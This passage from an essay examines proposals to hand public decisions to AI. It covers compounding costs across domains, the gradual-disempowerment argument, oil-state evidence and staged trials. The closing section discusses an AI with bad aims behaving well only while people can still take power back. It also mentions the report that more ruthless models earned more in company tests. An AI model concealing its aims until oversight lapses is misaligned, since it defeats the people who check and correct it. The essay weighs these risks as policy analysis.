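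### Why ten good handovers could make a bad one

Suppose an AI passed a fair test in every domain. During its trial in hospitals, people would still have been running the courts, the police and the newspapers, and the same would be true of each other trial. Together, the trials would show that each handover was an improvement when people kept control of everything else, but not what happens when people control none of it.

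In an invented society with ten domains, each handover brings a benefit of 10. Each pair of domains in the AI's hands also costs 3, because, for example, courts that rely on the same system as the police are less likely to notice its mistakes. There are k(k − 1) ÷ 2 pairs among k domains, so the net benefit is

10k − 3k(k − 1) ÷ 2.

| Domains handed over | Benefit | Cost from pairs | Net benefit |
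|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 4 | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| 7 | 70 | 63 | +7 |
| 10 | 100 | 135 | −35 |

Handing over any one domain on its own is worth 10, and handing over four is best, but handing over all ten is worse than handing over none. Yet each ministry could correctly report that the trial in its own domain had succeeded.

Combining domains could also help. Hospitals and ambulances might coordinate better if the same AI ran both, which would add to the benefit from each service alone. A defender of the duty would need trials in which the AI ran several connected services at once, with results for the whole town as well as for each service.

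### How institutions could stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how such a cost might arise without any AI seizing power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work to function, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

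If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to companies that didn't. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people wanted. A state funded by taxes on AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to give citizens a say. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse. All this could happen even if every manager made sensible decisions.

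In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little influence over what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land or energy because AI businesses outbid them. Making each AI faithful to its designers wouldn't prevent this, since an AI that serves a company will help the company do without workers.

Critics have questioned both the danger and its urgency. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that because the change would be gradual, people could understand it better as it happened and respond more effectively than they could today, perhaps with AI's help. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong incentive to stop it. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* thought power becoming concentrated in a few people was more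 likely than everyone losing it. People might also keep their incomes by owning shares in AI companies or taxing them.

The reply about gradual change holds as long as people can still act when they notice the problem. Strikes would lose their force early, because employers would no longer need the strikers, but votes might keep theirs. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. That counts against the idea that states serve only the people whose labour they need, although workers may also support this generosity because they expect to retire themselves.

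Countries that live on oil money are a partial test because their governments depend less on taxing workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found that oil generally hadn't made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So the mechanism is plausible but far from certain, and strong institutions may be able to resist it. The commenter's alternative would hardly reassure most people, because they would lose their influence under it too.

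Bentham's Bulldog accepts that one good route to a handover would resemble gradual disempowerment, but he says it would put morally scrupulous AIs in charge rather than ones that only maximize profit. He compares this to each generation passing control to the next. But the next generation also needs food, homes and medical care, so it has its own reasons to maintain much of what the old one depends on.

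He would also have to show that institutions would choose scrupulous AIs even when less scrupulous ones made more money. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson is pleased that Luna treats its employees kindly, but etailment reports that more ruthless models were more profitable in the company's tests. A law could require companies to use the kinder models, as long as people still controlled the legislature.

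### Human governments and trials by stages

A defender might say that human governments would fail these tests too. Nobody tested democracy in a randomized trial before adopting it, and elected leaders have started disastrous wars. Bentham's Bulldog adds that representative democracy is already a kind of handover, because voters let politicians decide for them.

AI should be compared with existing governments, not perfect ones. But human governments have existed for centuries in many countries, so people know a good deal about how they fail, and voters can remove their representatives at the next election. Someone defending a duty to hand decisions to AI would need results for AI and officials on the same decisions. Some of those officials should have the AI's advice, because the same AI could advise a government instead of replacing it. As in medicine, people who use the AI may make fewer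 mistakes than people alone, which would leave less to gain from a full handover.

The most practical answer is to introduce AI in stages. A collision-avoidance computer once flew on scheduled flights with its display hidden from the pilots. An AI could likewise spend several years recording what it would do about real public decisions, and what results it expected, without officials seeing its advice. Randomly chosen towns could then let it decide about road repairs or school buses for a fixed term, after which the power would automatically return to people. If those towns did better than the others, they could give it larger decisions.

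This works only if success at one stage predicts success at the next. Luna's shop had a smaller predecessor in Anthropic's office, which an AI ran with help from Andon Labs. Anthropic admitted that it lost money at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that a second version, with an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, cut discounts by about 80% and became profitable. Luna then lost money in a street shop with rent and employees to pay. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is more positive about an AI-run café in Stockholm, but covers only its first two weeks.

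The last stage would be the hardest to justify from the earlier ones. As long as people can take power back, even an AI with bad aims has a reason to behave well, so good behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI would do once they couldn't. Studying its internal workings might help, if researchers could show that their methods reliably detect hidden aims deliberately trained into a test system. If they couldn't show this, a society could stop before the last stage and renew the AI's powers every few years. It would get much of the benefit of better decisions and keep the power to end the arrangement.
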